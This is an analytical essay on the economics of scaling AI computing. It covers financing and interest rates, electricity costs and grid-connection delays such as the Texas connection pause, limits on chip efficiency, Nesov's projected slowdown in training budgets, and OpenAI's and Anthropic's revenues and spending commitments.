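Planned data-centre investments worth an estimated $64 billion came to a halt in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). At least 47 large US projects were delayed or withdrawn by developers, or blocked by authorities, during the year, according to a count cited in Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times.

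These totals don't measure the effect of interest rates. More than 1,000 American communities tried to ban or restrict AI infrastructure in 2026. Analysts at Bernstein considered only about 35% of the planned US projects credible, so some of the cancelled ones might never have gone ahead even with cheap loans. SemiAnalysis reported earlier in the year that some cloud companies were abandoning projects because servers had become too expensive. It is hard to find a specific AI data centre that its owner cancelled because of higher interest rates.

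Financing deals have clearly suffered, though. QTS, a data-centre operator owned by the investment firm Blackstone, tried to borrow $800 million in October but raised only about $300 million. It couldn't find enough buyers and refused to offer much higher yields, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Junk, Now Investment Grade* (2026), a repost based on a Bloomberg report. Part of the new debt cost 2.45 percentage points more than the benchmark, whereas talks for a ten-year QTS bond in April had started at about 1.6 points. But QTS wanted the $800 million to replace an existing bank loan, so the shortfall left that loan in place and didn't stop construction.

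OpenAI, SoftBank's SB Energy and the Nvidia-backed cloud company Firmus also delayed or shelved plans to sell shares to the public. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November, at a lower target valuation than earlier estimates, as CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026) reported.

For neoclouds, delays in getting financing may be a bigger danger than the interest they pay. Some customers may cancel if a data centre isn't ready on time, so a developer that takes three extra months to find a lender could miss the deadline, lose the customer and have nothing to borrow against.

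### Does AI borrowing push up interest rates?

Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh said that hyperscalers were competing with other borrowers for capital and that this "partly explains" the rise in yields, according to Hindustan Times' *Why is Big Tech borrowing so much for AI*. Economists call it crowding out when such competition makes borrowing more expensive for everyone else. Low saving makes the competition worse, and American households were saving a smaller share of their income than at almost any time in the previous four years.

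The evidence that AI bonds draw money away from Treasuries is weak. The asset manager Pimco found no statistically significant rise in 10-year yields around the six biggest recent AI debt sales. Morgan Stanley's Vishwas Patkar pointed out that Treasuries and hyperscalers' bonds tend to attract different investors. The Institute of International Finance, a bankers' association, found that non-financial companies' share of global bond sales had stayed about the same.

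Pimco's test would miss a gradual effect. If investors already know Meta will borrow tens of billions during the year, yields adjust in advance and barely move on the day it sells the bonds. Patkar thinks AI raises rates mainly through the investment boom that the bonds help finance, which increases economic growth and the overall demand for capital.

There are other good explanations for higher yields. The war with Iran raised oil prices and inflation, the Federal Reserve responded by raising rates, and governments borrowed more. On 3 December Treasury yields slipped as the price of oil fell below $95 a barrel. Goldman Sachs forecasts that the 10-year yield will drop to 4.6% by the end of 2027, even though it expects hyperscalers to spend about $1.2 trillion that year, 50% more than in 2026. If Goldman's forecasts are right, AI borrowing is probably not the main cause of high yields. But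 Chris Della Fave of the advisory firm Post Oak Group doubts that yields would fall much even if the war and the oil market settled down, because AI companies are borrowing so much.

Crowding out is easier to see among companies. When AI companies keep borrowing at 6% or 7%, businesses with less profitable projects wait, as they did in October. But the effect was still limited in late November, when the average spread on US investment-grade bonds was below 0.8 percentage points, according to *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026). Matt Brill manages bonds at Invesco, which may hold these companies' debt.

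### Why an effect could still be on its way

The Federal Reserve started raising rates only in September 2026, and the latest spending figures cover July to September. When it raised rates earlier, starting in March 2022, hyperscalers' capital spending still grew 21% that year and dipped only in 2023. If interest rates partly caused that dip, a similar delay would put the effect of the 2026 increases in the second half of 2027.

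Companies can't quickly cancel what they have already ordered. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026. Those commitments span several years, however, and also cover energy and inventory. Meta will pay a fifth of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas and then rent them, with rent payments starting in 2028 and 2029.

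Existing debt also delays the effect of higher rates. About $4.4 billion of CoreWeave's roughly $50 billion of liabilities falls due by the end of 2026 and $6.2 billion in 2027, according to *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt* (2026). About four-fifths of the total therefore needs no refinancing before 2028. The hyperscalers will probably need the most outside money in 2027, when Brill expects their combined free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion.

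Even with later data, it will be difficult to separate the effect of interest rates from that of rising demand. Analysts expect the five hyperscalers' capex to grow 87% in 2026. If it would have grown 100% at the previous year's rates, higher rates would be preventing $55 billion of investment, but nobody could tell from the totals. There have also been only two episodes of rising rates to study, and in both, companies' expectations of AI rose sharply at about the same time as rates.

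Comparing companies that depend on loans with cash-rich ones gives some evidence of whether higher rates have slowed investment. If higher borrowing costs were already holding back construction, CoreWeave should have cut its plans before Alphabet did, and it hasn't. But the comparison is imperfect because high spreads can be a result of fast expansion as well as a limit on it. Lenders charge CoreWeave and Oracle more partly because these companies are borrowing so much to build.

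The weaker borrowers also account for a limited share of spending. Oracle and CoreWeave together plan to spend about $130 billion, compared with about $730 billion for the four largest companies. If both stopped investing and nobody took over their projects, total spending would fall by about 15%. At the 42% growth that analysts expect from the four largest companies in 2027, it would recover in less than six months. A wider loss of confidence among lenders would reduce spending much more.

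SpaceX could be a bigger test of whether higher interest rates slow AI investment. It plans to increase its capital spending from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027. In October it was in talks to raise $40 billion for Nvidia chips, in a deal expected to close in 2027.

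## Does electricity limit AI growth through its price or through delay?

Electricity costs little compared with the AI chips it powers, so even a large rise in its price would barely slow AI development. Waiting for a grid connection is far more expensive, because chips lose value even when idle.

### Why AI needs more power every year

One watt is one joule of energy per second, so a computer's power consumption depends on its speed and its efficiency:

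Power (watts) = operations per second ÷ operations per joule

Power consumption has to rise whenever computing performance grows faster than operations per joule. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measured both trends in 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. Between 2019 and 2025, performance grew 2.5x a year, while operations per joule grew only 1.34x. Together these rates imply that power grew about 1.9x a year, close to the paper's direct estimate of 2.0x (90% interval: 1.6x to 2.2x). The leading system of 2019 needed 13 megawatts (MW). The leader in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 MW, as much as 250,000 American households.

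If developers couldn't get any more power, their computing could grow only as fast as energy efficiency improves, at 1.34x a year. That is close to the 1.4x a year that Nesov expects once budgets stop growing, but the effects of the two limits don't add together. Power is mainly a problem for companies whose spending keeps growing. On a fixed budget, computing would grow 1.4x a year but the power it needs would grow only about 4% a year, so electricity would hardly be an obstacle.

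### How efficient can chips become?

Almost all the efficiency gains that Pilz and colleagues found came from better chips. Cooling and power conversion have become only slightly more efficient each year, and little is left to save there. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, GPUs use only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre. If GPUs became twice as efficient and nothing else improved, the same computing would need 20% less power. Processors, memory and network equipment therefore have to improve too.

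Recent sites suggest that efficiency is improving somewhat more slowly than 1.34x a year. Colossus used about 1,500 watts for each of its 200,000 chips, most of them H100s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that its successor has computing power equivalent to 1.1 million H100s and that the hardware draws 946 MW. Adding 40% for cooling and other overhead gives about 1,190 watts per H100-equivalent, a gain of 1.26x in about 16 months, or 1.2x a year. However, Epoch's power estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.4, which is more than the gain, and efficiency improves in jumps when new chips appear.

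Physics sets a distant limit on these improvements. Nearly all processors use CMOS transistors, which lose energy whenever they switch or send a signal along a wire. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates that CMOS processors could reach 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. If efficiency grows 1.34x a year, chips would reach that limit around 2041. The estimate is intended to be accurate only to an order of magnitude. If the true limit is 20 times the 2023 level, chips would reach it around 2033, and if it is 2,000 times, around 2049. Progress could slow well before then as the easier improvements run out.

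### What electricity costs

One gigawatt (GW) running all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity. At $60 per megawatt-hour, this costs $0.53 billion, or $0.63 billion if cooling adds 20%. The one-gigawatt data centre priced earlier has capital costs of $9.14 billion a year at a 5% cost of capital, so electricity is about 6% of the combined cost.

Doubling the electricity price would therefore raise the total cost by only about 6%, roughly as much as raising the cost of capital from 5% to 7%. Even with Foxconn's figure of $1.3 billion for the electricity bill, doubling the price would add only 12%.

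Electricity would cost more if AI companies had to pay for new power stations. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study, Epoch AI considered gas plants that capture their carbon emissions, and allowed for a large premium on running costs. Building and running these plants would add about 20% to the cost of the GPUs. Epoch expected this to rise to 40% by 2030. It assumed that computing per dollar would double every two years and computing per watt every three, so each dollar of GPUs would need twice as much power by then. The gap between the two trends now looks smaller. If price-performance improves 1.4x to 1.49x a year and efficiency 1.34x, the power needed per dollar of chips will take between 6 and 16 years to double.

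### What a year's wait costs

Suppose the same data centre is finished but waits a year for electricity. With chips improving 1.4x a year, its $34 billion of equipment loses 29% of its value, or $9.7 billion. Interest on the whole $50 billion investment adds $2.5 billion. In total, the wait costs about $12 billion, as much as 19 years of the data centre's electricity. If chips improve only 1.2x a year, the total is about $8 billion.

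$12 billion comes to about $230 per megawatt-hour when spread over the electricity that the data centre would use in five years. The owner could therefore pay almost five times the normal electricity price for the whole life of the equipment before waiting a year became cheaper. The loss from a year's delay is similar when measured by rent, since the five-year contracts that Cape Fear Advisors collected bring in $10–19 billion a year per gigawatt.

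A company that knows about a delay in advance can order its chips later and get better ones. It loses a year of business, but it doesn't have billions of dollars of hardware standing idle.

For the industry as a whole, a fixed delay postpones growth without changing its rate, as a single price increase would. Growth stays slower only if the wait keeps getting longer. Suppose companies double their orders for power capacity each year, but the wait lengthens by six months every year. Each year's order then arrives 18 months after the previous one, and capacity grows 1.6x a year instead of 2x.

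### Where the delays come from

The US had about 1,200 GW of generating capacity in 2023 but produced only 477 GW on average, according to Epoch's 2024 study. Some of the unused capacity is solar and wind, which depend on the weather, and some is needed for the days of highest demand. But *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) argues that the country has enough electricity for its data centres and that the problem is getting it to them.

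Before a large customer or a new power station connects, the grid operator has to study whether the existing lines and substations can carry the extra power. If they can't, someone has to upgrade them. Epoch's 2024 study gives these lead times for the US:

| Project | Time |
|---|---|
| Building a gas or solar plant | Under 2 years |
| Delivery of a large transformer | Up to 2 years |
| Building a power station of more than 3 GW | About 5 years |
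| Connecting a new power station to the grid | About 5 years on average |
| Completing a transmission line | About 10 years |

Epoch AI reports that the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a developer that needs a new transmission line can't expect it in time. Equipment has also become scarcer since 2024. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency's summary of its 2026 report.

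Grid operators also receive requests for far more power than developers will use. In the UK, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Some of those projects will never go ahead, but operators can't easily tell which.

Local opposition, which is partly about electricity prices, causes further delays. A price rise that adds 6% to an AI company's costs can be a serious burden for a household. The IEA points out that new data centres can lower prices where the grid has spare capacity, because its fixed costs are spread over more customers. But where supply is tight, voters have good reason to object, and governments can respond by refusing connections.

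### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered Texas regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the state's main grid until they had audited every project in the queue, which held more than 1,800. Large customers had requested 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, compares these requests with Texas's record demand of 91 GW, set in July.

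Developers have to disclose their financing, ownership, tax breaks, and expected use of power and water. The state had previously asked 377 data-centre companies about power and water, and only 28 replied, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. The grid operator, ERCOT, also postponed its "Batch Zero" study, which was meant to determine how much power each project in the first group could have.

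The order has large exceptions. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) explains that the order may not cover about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or sites that generate all their own power and stay off the grid. It also describes draft rules under which a developer leaving the queue would lose 80% of the deposit left after utility costs. This would discourage speculative applications but also give companies already in the queue a reason to stay. Regulators were considering larger refunds.

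The audit had no announced end date, and National Law Review advised lenders to allow for open-ended delays. In mid-August, *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reported that key details were still missing and that policy watchers questioned how much the audit would curb growth. The state's agriculture commissioner dismissed the order as all talk.

The pause applies to new connections, so sites that are already running, such as OpenAI's in Abilene, can keep operating. Since a large site takes about two years to build, any lasting effect would probably appear around 2028. New York began a year-long halt of its own in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. If more states did the same, the wait would lengthen across much of the country.

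### What companies have built so far

Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, was the world's largest AI data centre in November 2026, with 1,037 MW for its computing hardware. Colossus 2 had 946 MW and Abilene 824 MW. These figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and exclude power for cooling.

The table adds Epoch's standard allowance for overhead, 20% for hyperscalers and 40% for other owners, so that such sites can be compared with the trend Pilz and colleagues extrapolated.

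| Middle of year | Trend for the largest system | Largest site by total power |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.6 GW | Colossus 2, about 1.3 GW |
| 2027 | 1 GW | Colossus 2, about 2.1 GW (planned) |
| 2028 | 2 GW | Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, about 2.7 GW (planned) |
| 2029 | 5 GW | |
| 2030 | 9 GW | |

Companies are about a year ahead of the trend, but their lead is shrinking. The largest site's power would grow only about 1.4x a year from 2026 to 2028. Epoch AI leaves out sites where construction hasn't started, so a larger site could still appear by 2028. Schedules can also slip. Epoch expected Colossus 2 to have the computing power of 1.4 million H100s in 2026, about a quarter more than the site had in August.

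In a 2024 study, Epoch forecast how much power the largest training run would need in 2030. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s using 27 MW. If training compute kept growing 4x a year, a run in 2030 would use about 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch expected chips to be four times as efficient by then, shorter number formats to further halve the energy used, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or about 6 GW.

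Epoch estimated that a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW by 2030, while a company training across several sites might have 2 to 45 GW. Companies passed 1 GW at a single campus four years early. Reaching 6 GW by 2030 would take growth of about 1.5x a year from Colossus 2's current size. A later forecast by Epoch and the research institute EPRI is a little lower, at more than 4 GW for a leading training run, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*.

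Total AI data centre capacity has grown faster than Epoch AI expected. Its 2024 study projected that AI data centres in the US would have about 30 GW by 2030, up from 3 GW at the end of 2023. By the end of 2025, AI data centres worldwide already had about 30 GW. If half of that was in the US, as Epoch AI has assumed elsewhere, the country had about 15 GW, more than twice what it would have had by growing at a constant percentage rate towards the forecast. The figures come from different methods, but the gap is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

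The 2024 study also concluded that power would probably be the first limit on larger training runs, but by December 2025 Epoch was arguing that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. The newer view fits the rental market in 2026, when rents for old A100s rose, probably because newer chips were hard to get. If power were the scarcest input, owners would have a strong reason to unplug their A100s and use the electricity for chips that do much more work per watt. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027, so chips may remain the tighter limit for another year.

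The IEA expects data centres' electricity use to grow more slowly on average through 2030 than it did in 2025. Data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, while global electricity demand grew 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency projects 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. Its 2025 report, *Energy demand from AI*, had projected 945 TWh, so the forecast has barely changed despite the surge in spending since then. The IEA says bottlenecks in energy equipment and chip manufacturing have made faster growth before 2030 less likely.

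Electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 25% a year. With efficiency improving 1.34x a year, computing in these data centres would grow about 1.7x a year, well below recent rates but faster than on the slow path. Electricity wouldn't be the only cause of this slowdown, since the projection also reflects chip shortages and the availability of funding.

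### Ways round the grid

Many American developers plan to generate their own electricity from gas. An on-site plant has no grid to fall back on when a turbine breaks down or demand jumps, so the IEA calculates that developers need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses. A site that draws 1.2 GW in total would need 1.6 to 2 GW of gas plant. At the $900 per kilowatt in Epoch's 2024 study, that would cost $1.4–1.8 billion, or about $4–5 billion with carbon capture. Turbine prices have probably risen since, but even twice the cost without carbon capture would be well below the $12 billion cost of waiting a year.

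The bigger problem is getting the turbines. A gas plant takes less than two years to build once the equipment arrives, but so many buyers are competing for turbines that the IEA doubts on-site gas will be a faster way to power data centres at scale. About a fifth of the US projects it tracks by satellite have started clearing land or building. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15–27 GW of data centres by 2030, mostly in the US. The Belfer Center reports that some companies use smaller, less efficient gas engines instead of turbines. For Colossus 2, xAI put its turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval there sooner.

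Another option is to accept a grid connection that the operator can interrupt when demand is highest. The operator can agree to this sooner because the site doesn't add to the peak that the grid has to handle. A data centre that has to shut down for 100 hours a year loses 1.1% of its computing, worth about $110 million at the yearly cost used above. If the arrangement gets it connected a year earlier, the gain far exceeds that loss. This suits training runs, which developers can save and resume later, better than services that customers use all day.

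Batteries can keep a data centre running during such interruptions. They also protect the grid from sudden changes in demand, because AI servers' power draw can swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. At an assumed price of $250 per kilowatt-hour, enough batteries to run the 1.2 GW site for four hours would cost $1.2 billion. Batteries don't generate electricity, so they can't replace a grid connection or a power station. The IEA thinks data centres could have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030.

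Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, each with a smaller grid connection that is easier to get. Each site trains on a different part of the data, and the sites then exchange their updates to the model. In a 2024 study, Epoch considered data centres on an 11,000 km loop of fibre across the US. Signals would take about 0.11 seconds for each exchange, short enough for training runs far larger than the one Epoch expected in 2030.

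The amount of data is a harder problem. With one of the best network switches of 2024, exchanging updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about 5 seconds. At the low end of the capacity Epoch expected by 2030, it would take less than a tenth of a second. Epoch considered the cost of the extra fibre modest compared with that of the chips. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Splitting training across sites avoids the need for a single 6 GW campus, but the sites together still need 6 GW.

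Companies can get more electricity by building data centres abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that US projects still move faster than those in most other countries, but grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are becoming tighter constraints. Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates will grow from the equivalent of 250,000 H100s at the end of 2026 to 2 million at the start of 2028, more than it projects for New Carlisle that spring. Sites abroad depend on US permission to export the chips, and the IEA warns that data centres in conflict zones have already become targets.

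## How long can spending on AI computing keep growing?

In 2025 Nesov argued that budgets for AI training systems would stop growing by about 2029 unless AI became a transformative commercial success. Companies have since kept up with his projection, and their revenue has grown enough to push that date back, perhaps by two years. Pushing it back much further is hard, because at recent growth rates AI spending would take an implausible share of the world's output by the early 2030s.

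### Nesov's arithmetic

*Slowdown After 2028* follows the largest training systems in steps of two years.

| Year | System | Operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4's | 7 × 10^18 | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10^20 | $4–5bn |
| 2026 | OpenAI's Abilene site | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28bn |
| 2028 | Projection | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140bn |
| 2030 | Projection | | $770bn |

Costs grew 2.35x a year between 2024 and 2026, or about 5.5x over the two years. At that rate, the cost would reach $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered "borderline plausible" for one company. It would reach $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody could fund unless AI had become far more capable by then.

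The 2028 system would be about 2,000 times as fast as GPT-4's (3.55^6 ≈ 2,000). If budgets then stayed flat, computing would grow only as fast as chips improve, at 1.4x a year. Another 2,000-fold increase would take:

ln(2,000) ÷ ln(1.4) = 22.6 years

Developers would therefore need until about 2050 to repeat what they had done in six years.

Nesov's ceiling depends on how much an AI company can earn. Today's technology giants sell something mildly useful to almost everyone, and he thinks this is worth on the order of $100 billion a year to each company. He guessed that an AI company of that size could afford a $200 billion project every two years. If AI could do much of people's work, the ceiling would be much higher, because the market would be a share of the world's wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars a year.

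### Objections to the 2050 date

Commenters pointed out that Nvidia's large profit margin could shrink, and Nesov estimated the largest possible saving. A training system of 100,000 H100s costs about $49,000 per chip, including about $34,000 for the server. Even if 90% of the server's price were profit, removing it would cut the total by only 62%, equivalent to 2.8 years of progress at 1.4x a year. If competition removed the margin before 2029, developers would get the extra computing during the fast period, and the later slowdown would look even sharper.

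Another objection is that budgets probably won't stay flat for two decades. Nesov accepted this and used the telecoms boom to estimate how much they might grow. The largest projects of around 2000, by companies such as Global Crossing and Level 3, cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. In 2025 a hyperscaler could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If AI companies' yearly budgets also tripled by 2050, a training system that used two years' budget would cost $840 billion, six times the 2028 figure. This would bring the date forward by about five years, to 2045. Nesov didn't expect growth to be steady, and imagined many bankruptcies in the early 2030s followed by faster growth from a lower level.

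A third commenter thought Nesov was too optimistic, because flat chip spending would also hold back chip research and slow hardware progress almost to zero. Nesov replied that he was using the 1.4x trend as an anchor rather than predicting it with confidence. He added that chip research takes many years to produce results, so the large investments of the 2020s could still lead to better chips in the 2030s.

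The table shows how much these disagreements matter. The 1.2x rate is the more pessimistic estimate from the discussion of chip progress earlier.

| After 2028 | Growth in computing | Another 2,000-fold increase by |
|---|---|---|
| Flat budgets, chips improve 1.4x a year | 1.4x | 2050 |
| The same, after a one-time 60% price cut | 1.4x | 2048 |
| Budgets grow 1.1x a year, chips improve 1.4x | 1.54x | 2045 |
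| Budgets grow 1.1x a year, chips improve 1.2x | 1.32x | 2055 |
| Flat budgets, chips improve 1.2x a year | 1.2x | 2070 |

The rate of chip progress changes the date by up to 20 years, far more than Nvidia's margins do. Even the fastest of these paths is much slower than 3.55x a year, so most of the slowdown remains even if the objections are right. The more important uncertainty is whether budgets will stop growing when Nesov expected.

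### How the projection has held up

The 2026 step has arrived roughly on schedule. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, matches the speed that Nesov projected for Abilene. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year, which is close to Nesov's 3.55x.

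Costs have been somewhat higher than Nesov expected. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle cost $35 billion when it had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. Nesov had expected Abilene to provide more computing than that for less money.

The largest single site on Epoch AI's list for 2028 is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at about 2.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so this site would cost roughly $100 billion, less than Nesov's $140 billion training system. But companies can train across several sites, so their total capacity better indicates what they could use for one model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, a $140 billion training system would use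 less than a third of OpenAI's capacity.

SpaceX plans capital spending of $278 billion in 2027, about twice the $140 billion cost of Nesov's 2028 system. Plans can change, but $140 billion no longer looks like the most one company could spend.

### Bigger projects take longer

Even a company with unlimited money has to wait for its computers. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued that this wait gets longer as projects get bigger. They define the lead time as the period from planning a new model to deploying it.

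| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

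Uncertainty about what the computing will earn slows investment. One rough estimate is that this adds about a year for each tenfold increase in computing. Few investors would pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. Investors are more likely to fund a tenfold expansion, see how much money it makes, and then decide on the next one.

If the first tenfold step takes two years, the second three and the third four, the thousandfold increase takes nine years instead of six, and growth falls from 3.2x a year in the first step to 1.8x in the third. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing in 2025. If that kept growing 2.2x a year, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Edelman and Ho estimated that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

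They acknowledged that the effect could be much smaller, perhaps four months for each tenfold increase. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have raised the money. Training compute could also keep growing 5x a year for a year or two after growth in total compute slowed, if companies moved computing from other uses to training.

Growth in the leading companies' spending has so far sped up. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI's spending on computing is growing 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x. New computing capacity worldwide is growing more slowly, at about 2.5x a year. That growth shows signs of slowing further, but Epoch AI says the signs aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

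Investors have also been less cautious than Edelman and Ho expected. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue surged. About $34.5 billion of this debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while lenders without this protection, who are also repaid last, get 8.5%.

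Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing. I am more cautious about larger projects, because the financing depends on suppliers that can absorb big losses.

Broadcom could reportedly lose up to $29 billion on roughly one gigawatt. The partners hope to fund more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028. If Broadcom gave the same protection to all of it, its exposure could approach $600 billion.

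Chip factories have the longest lead times, and most of that wait is still to come. The memory shortage of 2026 may be an early effect. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, is growing 3–4x a year while demand grows about 10x.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Whether budgets can keep growing depends largely on revenue. Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so its figures come from company statements, press reports and outside estimates.

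| | Revenue | Annualised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6bn | | Company filing |
| Anthropic, April–June 2026 | $11.6bn | $46bn | Company filing |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $16.8bn | $67bn | Press report |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | | Over $25bn | Epoch AI |
| Both companies, August 2026 | | $105bn | Epoch AI |

The combined figure comes from Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), which puts it at $30 billion at the start of the year. Subtracting Anthropic's third-quarter rate gives a rough estimate of about $38 billion for OpenAI in August. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) notes that Anthropic left its current annualised revenue blank in the filing.

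Anthropic's growth is already slowing. Its revenue rose about 2.4x between the first and second quarters, but only 45% between the second and third, according to figures in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Growth of 45% a quarter is still 4.4x a year, and would take Anthropic's annualised revenue past $100 billion around the end of 2026. Nesov associated that amount with a technology giant selling something mildly useful to everyone.

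Revenue is also covering more of the cost of computing. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Anthropic made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter.

### What they have promised to spend

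According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade and must pay much of it whether or not it uses the computing. A New York Times tally cited by The Indian Express is higher, at $807 billion, because it includes agreements whose final cost depends on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver.

Spread evenly over ten years, these commitments come to $50–80 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of close to $40 billion a year. The agreements would keep its spending high even if its revenue stopped growing, but they cover at most a doubling of that rate. Anthropic would need further agreements to keep its spending growing 4x a year for even one more year.

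OpenAI's reported plans also imply slower growth. It expects to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. In April, Quartz (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI planned to put around $600 billion into chips and data centres by the end of the decade. If that total covers 2026 to 2030 and annual spending starts at $50 billion, spending would grow about 1.45x a year and reach $220 billion in 2030. With chips improving 1.4x a year, the computing OpenAI buys would double annually, whereas its capacity has recently quadrupled each year.

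OODA Loop's *An Inside Look at OpenAI and Anthropic's Finances Ahead of Their IPOs* reports a higher forecast, in which OpenAI expects to spend $121 billion on computing for research alone in 2028. Steady growth towards the $600 billion total would allow only $105 billion for all computing that year. OpenAI also expects to use up $85 billion of cash in 2028, even with sales almost double those of 2027. The $122 billion it raised in its latest reported funding round would cover about 17 months of cash use at that rate. OpenAI may have revised both forecasts since its revenue grew over the summer.

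### Could one company afford a $770 billion system?

At a 5% cost of capital, the one-gigawatt data centre priced earlier costs about 18% of its purchase price a year, excluding electricity. On the same basis, Nesov's 2030 system would cost about $140 billion a year. A company willing to spend a third of its revenue on it would need annual revenue of $420 billion.

Anthropic could reach that by 2030 if its revenue grew about 1.6x a year from the third-quarter rate. This pace is far below its recent growth but would be extraordinary for a company of that size. The rest of its revenue would have to pay for staff and the computing used to serve its customers.

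The following step is much harder. A 2032 system on the same trend would cost about $4.2 trillion, and the company would need $2.3 trillion a year in revenue, roughly three times the highest revenue of any company today. Nesov's slowdown would then begin around 2031 instead of 2029, but later growth would be no faster. With flat budgets and chips improving 1.4x a year, another 2,000-fold increase would still take more than 22 years.

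### How soon spending would outgrow cash flow and the economy

Capital spending by the five hyperscalers has been growing about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations has been growing about 23%, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. At the four largest companies, capital spending overtook cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026, as Epoch AI had predicted.

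If both trends continued, spending would reach 150% of operating cash flow around the end of 2027 and 200% in late 2028. Starting from about $850 billion a year, the companies would then need about $1.3 trillion a year from lenders, shareholders or savings. They had raised $255 billion by June 2026, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). All US companies together sold $1.69 trillion of bonds in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The hyperscalers might be able to borrow that much for a year or two, but probably not for much longer unless their cash flow grew faster.

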